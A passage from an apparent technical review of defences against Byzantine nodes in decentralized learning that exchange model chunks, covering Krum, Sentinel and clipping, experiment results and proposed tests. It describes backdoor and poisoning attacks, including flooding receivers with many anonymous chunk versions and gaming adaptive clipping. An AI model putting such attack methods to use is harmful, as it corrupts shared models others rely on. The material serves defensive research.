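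The number of copies varies because the random graph links virtual nodes regardless of which chunk they carry. A node receives 64 copies per round. If each is equally likely to be of any of the eight chunks, about 44% of chunks arrive in fewer than eight copies. About 3.4% arrive in fewer than four, too few for Krum to tolerate even one bad copy.

A coordinator could remove this variation by drawing a separate random graph for each chunk, linking only the virtual nodes that carry it. Every node would then receive exactly eight copies of each chunk without any extra traffic. Shatter does not do this, and the coordinator would have to know which chunk each virtual node carries.

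In DivShare's standard set-up, a node receives six copies of each parameter on average if no link is slow. Nodes split their models differently, so only coordinate-wise rules apply directly. About 1.4% of parameters have fewer than the three copies the median needs.

### Every chunk has its own set of senders

When nodes gossip whole models, each node has one set of senders per round, but in Shatter it has a different set for every chunk, and any of these sets may contain too many Byzantine nodes.

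Take a node with eight received copies of each chunk and its own, and suppose that 10% of senders are Byzantine. Krum tolerates three bad copies among nine. The chance that four or more of the eight received copies are bad is 0.5%. With 16 chunks, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁶ ≈ 7.7%.

If 20% of senders are Byzantine, the two figures rise to 5.6% and 60%. The table compares Krum with the other rules. A chunk "fails" if it has more bad copies than the rule's guarantee covers, in which case an attack may succeed but is not certain to.

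| Rule | Bad copies tolerated among nine | One chunk fails, 10% Byzantine | At least one of 16 fails, 10% | One chunk fails, 20% Byzantine | At least one of 16 fails, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 15% |
| Krum | 3 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 60% |
| Bulyan | 1 | 19% | 96% | 50% | over 99.9% |

These odds are for one node in one round. Over 1,000 rounds with 10% Byzantine senders, Krum would fail on about 80 of the node's 16,000 chunks. With eight complete models per round, it would fail in about five rounds, but each failure would affect every parameter. The average share of unprotected parameters is the same in both cases.

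The calculation assumes that each received copy is an independent random draw and that different chunks have independent sets of senders. Shatter's random graph comes close to this in a large network. In a fixed graph where the same neighbours supply every chunk, the chunks fail together, and a node with too many Byzantine neighbours has them in every round.

The calculation also assumes that the node receives exactly eight copies of each chunk. In Shatter's default set-up, that number varies, which raises Krum's chance of failing on a chunk from 0.5% to about 2.8% when 10% of nodes are Byzantine, even if the node always sets *B* to the largest value the number of copies allows. Most of the increase comes from chunks with few copies.

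### Planning for the worst draw

A node has to choose *B* without knowing how many of its senders are bad. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) address this problem for complete models in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*. In their method, RPEL, each node requests models from *s* random nodes in every round and combines them with its own. If *b* of the *n* nodes are Byzantine, the number of bad models in one draw follows a hypergeometric distribution, because nodes are drawn without replacement, and averages *s* · *b*/(*n* − 1).

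The average number of bad models in a draw is a poor guide, because the bound has to hold for every honest node in every round. In one test, *n* was 100, *b* was 10 and *s* was 15, so a draw contained 1.5 bad models on average. But 90 honest nodes made 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, so El Mrini and colleagues had to allow for seven bad models among 16. They call this ratio, 0.44, the effective adversarial fraction. With more than ten Byzantine nodes, the fraction would have exceeded one half, where robust rules fail.

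Accuracy on MNIST stayed very high in this test, even though the attackers could see the honest models and send a different model to each node. On CIFAR-10, with three of 20 nodes Byzantine, requesting six models per round gave about the same accuracy as requesting all 19. Both tests used a trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing, and most draws contained far fewer attackers than the bound allowed.

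The theory gives a sufficient sample size. For *T* rounds, *H* honest nodes and a chance *p* that the bound always holds, it is, before rounding up,

*s* ≥ max{ 1/(½ − *b*/*n*)², 3*n*/*b* } · ln( 4*TH*/(1 − *p*) ) + 2.

For the MNIST example with *p* = 95%, the formula requires 428 models, but the network has only 100 nodes. El Mrini and colleagues therefore calculate *s* directly from the hypergeometric distribution. The formula is more useful for showing that the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds. In simulations of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 random models per node were enough to keep an honest majority in every draw over 200 rounds.

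The same reasoning extends to chunks, although the paper does not cover them. If nodes request *s* random copies of each of 16 chunks, there are 16 times as many draws, or 288,000 in the MNIST example. The chance that some draw contains more than seven bad copies rises from about 2.6% for complete models to about 34%, if the draws are independent. Requesting 16 copies of each chunk instead of 15 lowers the chance of too many bad copies anywhere in the training to below 2%, because an honest majority of 17 copies allows eight bad ones. Krum as published needs a larger margin, so it would take about 20 requested copies. A node that can request as many copies of each chunk as it needs therefore receives only a little more data than it would with complete models, though it sends 16 times as many requests.

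This result depends on the receiver choosing the senders. In DivShare, the sender chooses the recipients, so a Byzantine node can send each chunk to more than six nodes. If six of the 60 nodes sent every chunk to everyone, an honest node would hold six bad copies of each parameter and about 6.4 honest ones, including its own, so a tenth of the nodes would supply almost half the copies. Having receivers request chunks prevents this, but a node that requests a chunk from a particular peer knows whose chunk it is, which conflicts with the anonymity that Shatter and UnlinkableDFL provide.

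### Keeping copies from earlier rounds

Training with a server has a similar problem when only some nodes take part in each round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) defines a Byzantine-majority round as one in which most participants are Byzantine. A rule that uses only that round's vectors cannot be used to identify the honest group. With random sampling, the chance of avoiding such rounds shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

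Their method, DeMoA, has the server store the latest momentum from each node, a weighted sum of the node's recent gradients. In every round, the server slightly shrinks the stored vectors from absent nodes, stores the new ones and applies a robust rule to all *n* vectors. The share of bad candidates therefore equals the share of Byzantine nodes in the whole system, whichever nodes take part in the round. With 20% of nodes Byzantine and 10% taking part per round, DeMoA was the most accurate of the methods that Otsuka and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, and it worked where existing methods failed.

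Stored vectors can also fill in missing parameters. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), each node sends only the largest entries of its update, which may be at different positions for different nodes. The server adds each node's entries to an estimate it stores for that node, then aggregates the complete estimates.

A gossip node could do the same if it knew who sent each chunk. In DivShare's standard set-up, a node receives a given parameter from a given sender about once every ten rounds. A node that kept the latest value from every sender would soon have close to 60 candidates per parameter instead of about seven.

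This requires storing 60 models, many of them several rounds old. Old gradients are useful in DeMoA because the server takes small steps, which keeps old gradients close to the current ones. Gossip nodes usually exchange parameters, and each trains its own model, so DeMoA's guarantee does not directly apply to them.

### Several versions from one anonymous node

The counts so far assume that each node supplies at most one copy of a chunk. This is hard to enforce when chunks are anonymous, because a Byzantine node can send many slightly different versions of the same chunk and the receiver cannot tell that they came from one node.

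UnlinkableDFL removes duplicates but does not limit how many different versions of a chunk one node can send. Feng and colleagues exclude flooding attacks from their anonymity analysis. Their Byzantine tests do not cover the problem either, because each malicious node split a single corrupted model into chunks.

In a network of 20 nodes that all exchange slices, one Byzantine node faces 19 honest copies. If the operator has set *B* to 4, the Byzantine node can void FragKrum's guarantee by sending five versions. Even if *B* rises with the number of copies, 17 versions break Krum's condition. With 20, the attacker has a majority, and no rule that relies only on the copies can reliably identify the honest group.

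Verified membership does not solve the problem in Shatter. A Byzantine node with eight virtual nodes could have all of them send versions of chunk 3. If 10% of nodes did this, an honest node would receive on average 6.4 bad copies of chunk 3 and 7.2 honest ones. Its own copy would bring the honest total to about eight, with which Krum can tolerate only five bad copies. The node would receive no bad copies of the other seven chunks, but a backdoor may need only a few layers or parameters.

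*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) considers Sybil attacks, in which the extra votes come from false identities. The attacker may send identical updates or vary them so that each resembles an honest update in scale. The proposed defence checks the identity of every participating hospital, but it does not protect against a verified hospital that poisons its own updates.

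Some anonymous systems for complete updates limit each participant to one contribution per round. *VeilFL* (2026) uses a value that stays the same within a round and changes between rounds, because without any pseudonym, one credential could submit several updates in a round. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a system for vehicles and roadside units, uses signatures with the same property. Each roadside unit can detect two updates from one vehicle in the same round without learning which vehicle sent them or linking them to earlier rounds.

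If a node used the same value for all its chunks in a round, any receiver could group them by sender, which Shatter and UnlinkableDFL try to prevent. A value that also differed for each chunk position would avoid this. A receiver could then reject a node's second version of chunk 3 without learning which copy of chunk 4 came from that node. The node could still send different versions to different receivers, as it can in ordinary gossip.

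### Larger networks of neighbours or fewer chunks

The simplest way to fix a shortage of copies is to send more of them. In Shatter, doubling *r* from 8 to 16 raises the data each node sends per round from 17 models' worth to 33. If exactly *r* copies of each chunk arrived and 20% of senders were Byzantine, this would cut the chance that Krum fails on at least one of 16 chunks from 60% to 11%.

With four chunks instead of 16 at the original *r*, the chance that at least one chunk fails drops to 21%, with no added traffic. It drops only because there are fewer chunks. Each chunk is as likely to fail as before, and a failure now affects a quarter of the model.

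Fewer chunks also mean less privacy. Biswas and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given example was in a node's training data, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. The median was 58% with 16 chunks, 83% with two and 88% with whole models. The models' average accuracy fell slightly, from 55.3% with 16 chunks to 53.2% with two.

Defences that compare each incoming chunk with the node's own don't need a minimum number of copies. In the example with three neighbours, a node that receives a single copy of a chunk can clip the copy's difference from its own chunk to length *τ* and average the clipped copy with its own, so the chunk moves by at most *τ*/2. Even if an anonymous attacker sends extra versions, the average of the clipped copies stays within *τ* of the node's own chunk. But this limit applies to a single round, so an attacker who supplies most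 of the copies in every round can keep pulling the chunk in the same direction.

### Sending the same chunk in the same round

Nodes can also concentrate their traffic by agreeing on which chunk to send each round. If all neighbours send the same chunk, a node needs only four neighbours to tolerate one bad copy with Krum and six with Bulyan, however many chunks there are. If each neighbour instead picks one of *k* chunks at random, the node needs 4*k* and 6*k* neighbours just to receive enough copies of each chunk on average.

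Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, use this idea with a server. In each round of their method, RoSDHB, the server picks a random set of positions, and every node sends its gradient values for those positions only. The server and the nodes can generate the same set from a common seed, so nobody has to transmit it. The method then works as follows:

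1. The server multiplies the received values by *d* divided by the number of positions, to compensate for the missing ones, and fills the other positions with zeros.
2. It adds the result to a running average that it keeps for each node.
3. It applies a robust rule to the running averages and updates the model.

Here the zeros are in the same positions for every node, so they add nothing to the distance between two candidates.

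If each round covers 1/*k* of the parameters, the bound on the squared gradient after *T* rounds has two parts. One is proportional to *k*/*T*, so with ten chunks, training needs ten times as many rounds to make this part equally small, which cancels the saving in traffic per round. The other part comes from the Byzantine nodes and the differences between honest nodes' data, and it does not shrink with more rounds or grow with *k*.

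In practice, the saving was larger than this bound suggests. Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method in which each node picks its own random positions. Ten honest nodes trained alongside one or more attackers, who used techniques from *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough*, and the server used a trimmed mean. On MNIST, when nodes sent at most a tenth of the values, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, where nodes sent at least a quarter, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. Attackers slowed RoSDHB more when nodes sent fewer values.

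The comparison does not isolate the effect of common positions, because the two methods also use momentum differently. RoSDHB needs a server that knows which node sent each vector, and its nodes all start each round from the same model.

If all nodes in a gossip network exchanged the same chunk each round, they would no longer share the full model every round. Each chunk would be exchanged once every *k* rounds on average, while every node kept training its own version. The honest copies would drift further apart between exchanges, so a bad copy could differ more from them without standing out. Privacy would also be weaker if neighbours stayed the same, since each neighbour would eventually collect every chunk of a node's model, although from different stages of training.

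## What experiments on chunked gossip have found

Only three public experiments appear to combine chunked gossip with Byzantine nodes, and their set-ups have little in common. In 2024, Pham and colleagues ran a backdoor attack on the partitioned token algorithm without any defence. In a 2025 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, Donev tested two attacks and three defences. Feng and colleagues tested FragKrum, the chunk-by-chunk version of Krum, in their 2026 paper on UnlinkableDFL.

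| | Partitioned token gossip (2024) | Three-chunk gossip (2025) | UnlinkableDFL (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 100 or 150 | 16 | 20 |
| Neighbours per node | 20 on three of five graphs | 3 | 19 |
| Byzantine nodes | mostly 30% | 3, or 19% | 0 to 10, or up to 50% |
| Chunks per model | 1, 4 and higher numbers | 3 | 7 by default |
| Model | logistic regression | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5 by default |
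| Data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | not named for this test |
| Attacks | backdoor | backdoor, label flipping | label flipping, noise, sign reversal |
| Defences | none | Sentinel, two kinds of clipping | FragKrum |
| Same test with complete models | yes | no | no |

### Backdoors without a defence

Pham and colleagues gave each node 250 MNIST images, with a similar mix of digits at every node. The nodes trained a logistic regression, a linear model with 7,850 parameters (one weight for each pair of pixel and digit, plus ten constants). Byzantine nodes trained on images with the nine-pixel trigger but otherwise followed the algorithm, so they did not enlarge their parameters or exaggerate their models' ages.

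The simulations varied *S*, the number of parts each node split its model into. At *S* = 1, nodes exchange complete models. With Byzantine nodes at random positions, honest nodes did worst at *S* = 1 and, on some graphs, at *S* = 4, where they misread many clean digits and were very sensitive to the trigger. With more parts, clean accuracy came close to that of a network without attackers, and the attack success rate stayed between 10% and 20%, falling as *S* rose. That rate was still 10 to 20 times as high as in a network without attackers.

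Pham and colleagues suggest that splitting the model dilutes the parameters that react to the trigger. In a logistic regression, a nine-pixel trigger involves 90 weights, about 1% of the model. At *S* = 1, one message from a Byzantine node contains all 90, but with many parts a message may contain only a few of them or none. If the trigger pixels are zero in clean images, honest training doesn't change their weights, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its pixel's value. Only merging with honest models can then shrink those weights.

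*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) derives a related effect for training with a server. If Byzantine nodes add random noise to their updates but every node sends only *M* of its *D* parameters, the expected squared length of each attacker's contribution falls to *M*/*D* of its value with full updates. This only partly supports the idea of dilution, because honest contributions shrink too. A backdoor also pushes the same parameters in the same direction every time, so its effect can build up over many messages in a way that random noise does not.

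The size of the effect in the simulations is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues compare each attacked network with an attack-free network that uses the best value of *S*, not the same value. Some of the poor accuracy at *S* = 1 may therefore come from exchanging complete models under this algorithm rather than from the attack. Splitting models into more parts also makes each message smaller, so unless nodes send more messages, both honest and malicious parameters spread more slowly.

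The effect of the number of parts also depended on the graph. In four of the five graphs, most nodes had a similar number of links, and using more parts reliably weakened the backdoor. In the fifth, the number of links per node followed Zipf's law, so a few hubs had very many links and most nodes had few. When Byzantine nodes were placed at random in this graph, using many parts sometimes made the backdoor more successful.

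Pham and colleagues also gave the Byzantine role to the best-connected nodes. On the Zipf graph, clean accuracy was on average 38% lower than with random positions, and the attack success rate was 48% higher. On a small-world graph, where most links are local and some reach far across the network, the same change altered one measure by only 1% and the other by 6%. (The paper's results section and conclusion differ on which figure belongs to which measure.) On the small-world graph, the attackers' positions hardly mattered when there were many parts.

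In another set of simulations, each node had a 20% chance of being online in any round. Complete models did much better than when every node was always online. Honest nodes began with poor accuracy but recovered, and the backdoor affected them less. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' absences, since the Byzantine nodes were offline as often as the honest ones. The simulations did not include attackers with reliable connections, who would have an advantage.

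Donev found much less protection from chunking. The experiment used 16 nodes in a fixed graph, each with three neighbours. Every node split its LeNet-5 model, a small image-recognition network with about 60,000 parameters, into three chunks and sent a different one to each neighbour in every round. All nodes started from the same random weights. Each held 3,125 CIFAR-10 images and took 30 training steps per round, for 300 rounds. The three Byzantine nodes stamped the same trigger on some of their images and gave those images the same target label. Donev ran each test three times.

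On IID data, the backdoor succeeded on 85% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 73.0% without an attack to 72.7%. Models in a network without attackers also gave the target label to 8% of triggered images, so ordinary mistakes account for a small part of the 85%.

Some honest nodes must have received the backdoor from other honest nodes. Three attackers with three neighbours each can send chunks directly to at most nine of the 13 honest nodes. If the backdoor's success rate had reached 100% on those nine and stayed at 8% on the other four, the average among honest nodes would have been 72%. Splitting the model into thirds did not stop honest nodes from rebuilding the backdoor and passing it on.

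### Why the two backdoor results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Donev used three chunks. The closest setting that Pham and colleagues tested was *S* = 4, where they too sometimes found honest nodes very sensitive to the attack. Their simulations showed strong resistance only with more parts, which Donev did not test.

The models differ in how they can represent a backdoor. A logistic regression can only add a fixed amount to the score for the digit 0 when the trigger pixels are bright. If merging with honest models halves that amount, it may no longer outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image. LeNet-5 has several layers and can learn the trigger as a separate feature, so a weakened backdoor may still change the answer. The backdoor's parameters also belong to filters that the network uses for ordinary images, and it is hard to predict whether honest training then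 erases or preserves the backdoor.

Training and communication probably matter too. Donev's attackers had over twelve times as many images per node, and they sent a fresh chunk to every neighbour in every round. An honest node with one Byzantine neighbour therefore received 300 malicious chunks over the run. If each chunk was a random third of the model, the attacker sent that node every parameter about 100 times. Dilution within a single round gives little protection against an attack repeated that often. In the partitioned token algorithm, parts go to random neighbours, so a node receives parts from any one attacker less regularly.

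The share of attackers does not explain the difference, because the simulations with the weaker backdoor had more of them, 30% compared with 19%.

In both experiments, the attackers trained on altered data and sent the results. Neither tests attackers who choose their parameters freely, although Donev's threat model allows for them. Syros and colleagues let attackers enlarge their updates, but in gossip where nodes exchanged complete updates. On CIFAR-10, with three of 30 nodes Byzantine, the backdoor succeeded almost every time after 100 rounds, while the models reached about 70% accuracy on clean images. A backdoor on this data set therefore doesn't depend on chunking, but the two set-ups are too different to establish whether chunking would have lowered the success rate.

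### Sentinel on incomplete models

Donev chose Sentinel and norm clipping, two defences designed for gossip with complete models, and added an adaptive form of clipping. The table gives all the results in per cent. In the non-IID version, each node had more images of some classes than of others, but nodes generally had more than one class.

| Data | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success | Accuracy, label flipping |
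|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | None | 73.0 | 72.7 | 85.1 | 9.9 |
| IID | Sentinel | 73.2 | 72.1 | 85.5 | 9.9 |
| IID | Norm clipping | 57.3 | 57.1 | 20.8 | 54.3 |
| IID | Adaptive norm clipping | 57.9 | 57.9 | 6.7 | 55.7 |
| Non-IID | None | 63.1 | 62.7 | 85.1 | 9.9 |
| Non-IID | Sentinel | 63.7 | 61.9 | 85.9 | 9.9 |
| Non-IID | Norm clipping | 43.8 | 42.0 | 23.1 | 41.9 |
| Non-IID | Adaptive norm clipping | 44.1 | 40.9 | 17.8 | 41.4 |

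Sentinel comes from a group whose first author also led the work on UnlinkableDFL. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, have each node judge incoming models by its own model and data, as in UBAR, but in three stages:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the node's own model and each neighbour's model, layer by layer, and average it over the layers. Discard models whose average falls below a threshold.
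2. Measure the loss of each remaining model on a sample of the node's own validation data. Average this with the same neighbour's losses in earlier rounds and compare the result with the node's own average loss. Neighbours with higher losses get less weight.
3. Use the length of the node's own model as a limit to rescale the neighbours' models, then take the weighted average.

Sentinel's first stage removes models that point in an unusual direction, so the node doesn't have to test them in the second. The third stage limits the influence of attackers whose models pass both tests but are unusually large. In the Sentinel paper's experiments with complete models and IID data, it performed better than existing defences against both backdoors and attacks on overall accuracy. Sentinel and the other robust rules tested all performed worse with non-IID data, because strict filtering also excludes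 honest nodes.

Sentinel made no visible difference when nodes exchanged chunks. Accuracy and backdoor success stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended network's, with or without an attack. Donev attributes the failure to missing parameters, because Sentinel compares whole models and each node sees only a third of a neighbour's.

That explanation fits the second stage best, because a loss test needs a complete model. A node could insert the chunk into its own model and test the combination, but two thirds of the tested parameters would be its own. The thesis does not specify how the adapted version measures loss.

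The missing parameters may matter less in the first stage. If each chunk is a random third of the model, a node still has about 20,000 numbers to compare. The cosine similarity computed from them is typically within about 0.01 of the value for all 60,000, unless a few large parameters dominate. Similarities for small layers would be noisier because they use fewer numbers. A contiguous third would be a much worse sample because it leaves out whole layers. Donev describes both ways of cutting the model but doesn't report which one the experiments used.

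A backdoor is also difficult for Sentinel to detect in a complete model. The loss test uses clean images, and the backdoored models in this experiment were almost as accurate on clean images as the others. Even a node that received all three chunks from a Byzantine neighbour might have had no reason to give them less weight, so it is unclear how much chunking contributed to the failure against the backdoor.

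The failure against label flipping is more surprising, because models trained on wrong labels should have a high loss on correctly labelled images. The Byzantine nodes gave random wrong labels to part of their data, and accuracy across the network dropped to 9.9%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. One possible reason Sentinel missed the malicious models is that it compares each model's loss with that of the node's own model. Once the node's own model has deteriorated, a malicious one no longer looks worse. The near-identical results with and without Sentinel also suggest that the filter let almost everything through, perhaps because Donev took its settings from the original paper, where they applied to complete models.

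Three nodes with wrong labels should slow the learning of 13 honest ones, but it is not obvious why they would make accuracy collapse, even on IID data. In the UnlinkableDFL test, label flipping lowered accuracy under plain averaging, while heavy noise made it collapse. Donev does not report what share of labels the attackers changed or how large their parameters were. Very large parameters could have caused the collapse in Donev's experiment, and this would also explain why clipping, which limits size, restored most of the accuracy.

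### Clipping and the accuracy it costs

Norm clipping was the only type of defence in Donev's experiment that worked against either attack. It follows the two-threshold method of Syros and colleagues, whose own results show how sensitive clipping is to the choice of threshold. They tested it on images of handwritten digits with 60 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, and complete updates:

- With a single threshold of 0.05 for all updates, training did not converge.
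- With a single threshold of 0.25, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 40%, but accuracy suffered badly.
- With single thresholds of 0.5 and 1, accuracy suffered less, and the attack success rate approached 100% again.
- With a threshold of 0.1 for neighbours and 1 for the node's own update, the attack success rate was 0% after 200 rounds, and accuracy was 96%.

A trimmed mean that removed one value at each end did not help at all, and the attack still succeeded every time.

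Donev applied the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 to chunks. A node shortened any incoming chunk update longer than 0.1 but left its own update unchanged, on the assumption that honest training stays within the limit of 1. On IID data, this clipping cut backdoor success from 85% to 21%. With clipping and no attack, ordinary mistakes produced a rate of 7%, so the backdoor still worked on some images.

Donev introduces adaptive norm clipping, which adjusts the limit for each neighbour to that neighbour's recent behaviour. A fixed limit can be too strict for a neighbour whose updates are usually as large as the node's own, and too lenient for an attacker who gradually sends larger ones. The node remembers a neighbour's last 20 updates and sets a norm factor between 0.01 and 0.2, but the thesis gives no formula for combining these settings. It also describes ordinary norm clipping in two ways, once with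 a fixed limit of 0.1 and once with a limit that is a percentage of the current norm. Another researcher therefore could not rebuild either defence from the text alone. Donev keeps the code in a private repository and offers access on request.

On IID data, the adaptive version reduced backdoor success to 6.7%, about the same as without an attack. It did less well on non-IID data, where backdoor success was 17.8%, compared with 8.2% without an attack and 23.1% with ordinary clipping. The attackers in these tests did not try to exploit the adaptation. An attacker who knew the rule could shape its history to get a higher limit, although the maximum factor would still restrict it.

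With no attacker present, both forms of clipping lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on IID data and 19 on non-IID data. Donev calls this loss modest, but on non-IID data it is almost a third of the correct answers. Against the backdoor, an operator would have to choose between 73% accuracy with a working backdoor and 57% or 58% accuracy with one that mostly fails. Clipping was clearly worthwhile against label flipping, since the undefended network learned nothing useful.

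It is tempting to blame the loss on thresholds that Syros and colleagues had set for complete updates, but a rough calculation points elsewhere. Suppose a node averages its own update with the clipped updates of three neighbours. With complete updates, three neighbours that all push in the same direction can move its model by at most 3 · 0.1 / 4 = 0.075. With chunks, suppose each neighbour sends a different third. Each third then has one incoming copy and moves by at most 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, and the whole model moves by up to

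√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.087.

The neighbours' total influence is therefore about the same with chunks as without, but a single Byzantine neighbour can have more influence. It can move the model by 0.025 with complete updates and by 0.05 with a chunk if no other copy of that chunk arrives to dilute it.

CIFAR-10 is also harder than handwritten digits, and nodes may rely more on one another to learn it. Nodes in Syros and colleagues' network had 12 neighbours on average, four times as many as in Donev's. Either difference could explain why the same thresholds reduced accuracy so much more in the thesis.

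Donev does not report the accuracy of nodes that train alone on their 3,125 images, so the results do not show whether clipping kept the benefits of collaboration. A node that ignores its neighbours is immune to their backdoors. If training alone gave an accuracy close to 57%, clipping would have stopped the backdoor mainly by keeping nodes from learning from each other. Fang and colleagues included a train-alone baseline in their tests of BALANCE.

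Donev's three runs differed little, mostly by well below one percentage point, but these doubts remain. All runs used a 16-node network with the same number of attackers, and Donev did not systematically vary the graph or the attackers' positions. Both Pham and colleagues and Syros and colleagues found that these two factors can change the outcome considerably.

### FragKrum with a copy from every node

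Feng and colleagues tested FragKrum with 20 nodes, all linked to one another. They increased the number of Byzantine nodes from zero to ten and trained for ten rounds. In one attack, Byzantine nodes trained on flipped labels, and in another, they added random noise with ten times the standard deviation of an honest update.

Under plain averaging, label flipping lowered accuracy and noise made it collapse. Under FragKrum, accuracy stayed close to the attack-free level with up to eight Byzantine nodes, the most the theorem allows for 20 copies, and often with more. FragKrum failed only when ten nodes flipped labels. Feng and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. In a supplementary test, FragKrum also remained effective against a sign-flip attack as long as there were enough candidates.

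Every node was linked to every other, so each could compare 20 copies of every slice, including its own. The test removed the sender labels but gave each node as many copies as a server would have. It shows that a node can run a Krum-like rule on anonymous slices, but not what happens when a node receives slices from only a few others, as is usual in gossip.

The noise attack was also easy to detect. If honest copies of a slice with *m* parameters differ by independent noise of standard deviation *σ* in each parameter, the squared distance between two of them again averages 2*mσ*². An attacker who adds noise of standard deviation 10*σ* raises the average squared distance to an honest copy to 102*mσ*², about 51 times as much. This ratio is the same in every slice because the noise covers all parameters evenly. Two noisy copies are farther apart still, at 202*mσ*², so the attackers do not improve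 one another's scores.

This also explains why FragKrum could withstand more than eight noisy nodes. With ten noisy copies, ten honest ones and a Byzantine bound of eight, each copy's score is the sum of the distances to its ten nearest neighbours. For an honest copy, these are nine honest copies and one noisy one, so its score is typically 9 · 2 + 102 = 120, in units of *mσ*². For a noisy copy, all ten are honest and at a distance of 102, so it scores 1,020. The theorem's limit applies to attackers who coordinate, whereas independent noise pushes the noisy copies apart. Nodes that flip labels are a more serious threat because they may learn similar mistakes and so produce similar models. Ten such models can form a cluster as large as the honest one, which probably caused the one failure.

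None of the attacks exploited Krum's known weaknesses. Feng and colleagues did not try the attack from *A Little Is Enough* that shifts every parameter slightly, Fang and colleagues' optimised attack, or a backdoor. Their sign-flip test resembles the attack that defeated Krum when nodes gossiped complete models, but in that attack the Byzantine nodes also halved the reversed average.

The test also lacked a run of Krum on complete updates in the same network, so its results are not enough to tell whether choosing slice by slice helped or hurt. The layer-by-layer tests by García-Márquez and colleagues are better evidence on that question, although they used a server.

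A separate test without attackers suggests that copies could run short when a node leaves. In a sparser network of 32 nodes, one node left after the fifth round. Nodes farther away recovered once the network found new routes, but the departed node's direct neighbours kept receiving fewer slices than expected because some routes no longer existed. FragKrum would then have fewer candidates and could tolerate fewer bad ones. Feng and colleagues did not test departures and attacks together.

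### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have run Krum or Bulyan on chunks in a sparse gossip network, although the literature is scattered and one could easily go unnoticed. *Mosaic Learning* (2026), which proposes a common framework for systems that gossip with chunks, reports that even the effect of chunking on ordinary learning remains largely unexplored.

Donev tested neither Krum nor Bulyan, repeating the usual argument that they need a server to collect all updates. Leaving them out was reasonable for this network, because three neighbours supply too few copies of a chunk for either rule's guarantee to hold. But Donev also concludes that research on chunked gossip should look for defences that are not based on robust aggregators like Sentinel. The evidence for this is one robust aggregator's failure on one small graph, with settings that came from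 another system. FragKrum, which is also a robust aggregator, did well on anonymous slices when there were enough of them.

UnlinkableDFL's standard network would suit the missing test. Each of its 32 nodes has only four direct neighbours, but slices also travel through other nodes, so a node usually receives enough copies for both FragKrum and a slice-by-slice Bulyan to tolerate at least one bad copy. Feng and colleagues used this network for most of their other experiments but switched to the fully linked one for the Byzantine tests so that every node would see the same corrupted candidates.

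A test that isolates the effect of chunking would have to separate the splitting of models from the loss of copies. One could compare three networks with the same nodes, data, starting weights and share of attackers:

- ten neighbours per node, each sending a complete model;
- 30 neighbours per node, each sending a random third, which gives the same traffic and the same average number of copies;
- ten neighbours per node, each sending a random third, which gives a third of the copies.

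A difference between the ten-neighbour network that exchanges complete models and the 30-neighbour network would come mainly from splitting the models, though the extra links would also spread information faster. A difference between the two networks that exchange thirds would come from having fewer neighbours and copies. Each network would need a run without attackers, and the attackers would have to know the rule they face. A run in which every node trains alone would show whether a defence had preserved any benefit from the exchange.

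## Dividing the aggregation among the nodes

In Donev's network, a node had too few copies of each chunk to judge any of them. With a technique from distributed computing, one node collects every node's copy of a given chunk, but no node receives another's complete update. The nodes divide the work that a server would otherwise do. Node 1 aggregates chunk 1 for everyone, node 2 aggregates chunk 2, and so on.

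### Butterfly All-Reduce

Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2021), in *Moshpit SGD*, describe the simplest version, Butterfly All-Reduce. With *n* nodes, it has four steps:

1. Every node cuts its vector into *n* chunks at the same places.
2. Every node sends chunk *i* to node *i*, for each *i*, and keeps the chunk that it will aggregate itself.
3. Node *i* averages the *n* copies of chunk *i*.
4. Node *i* sends the average to all the others, and every node joins the *n* averages into a complete vector.

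With 16 nodes and 16 million parameters, each node sends a different chunk of one million numbers to each of the 15 other nodes, then sends its averaged chunk to all 15, for a total of 30 million numbers. Gossiping its whole model to the same 15 nodes would take 240 million. Each node sees one sixteenth of every other node's update and, at the end, the complete average. All nodes finish with the same vector, so their models do not diverge as they do in gossip.

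Node *i* can also replace the average with a robust rule. With sixteen copies, Krum can tolerate six bad ones and Bulyan three. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean give the same result on chunks as on complete updates, but Krum would choose a copy separately for each chunk unless the nodes also added up their distances across chunks.

Dividing the work this way requires every node to be able to reach every other, which takes 120 connections for 16 nodes and almost half a million for 1,000. A single failed or slow node also delays all the others. In *Moshpit SGD*, Ryabinin and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging in small groups that change from round to round. For example, nine nodes arranged in a three-by-three grid reach the exact average in two rounds by averaging first along the rows and then along the columns. However, a group of three supplies only three copies of each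 chunk, and the method deals with unreliable nodes rather than Byzantine ones.

Dividing the aggregation also creates a new way to attack. If seven of 16 nodes are Byzantine, they aggregate 44% of the parameters, and they can ignore the robust rule and return any values they like for those parameters.

### Clipping around a moving centre

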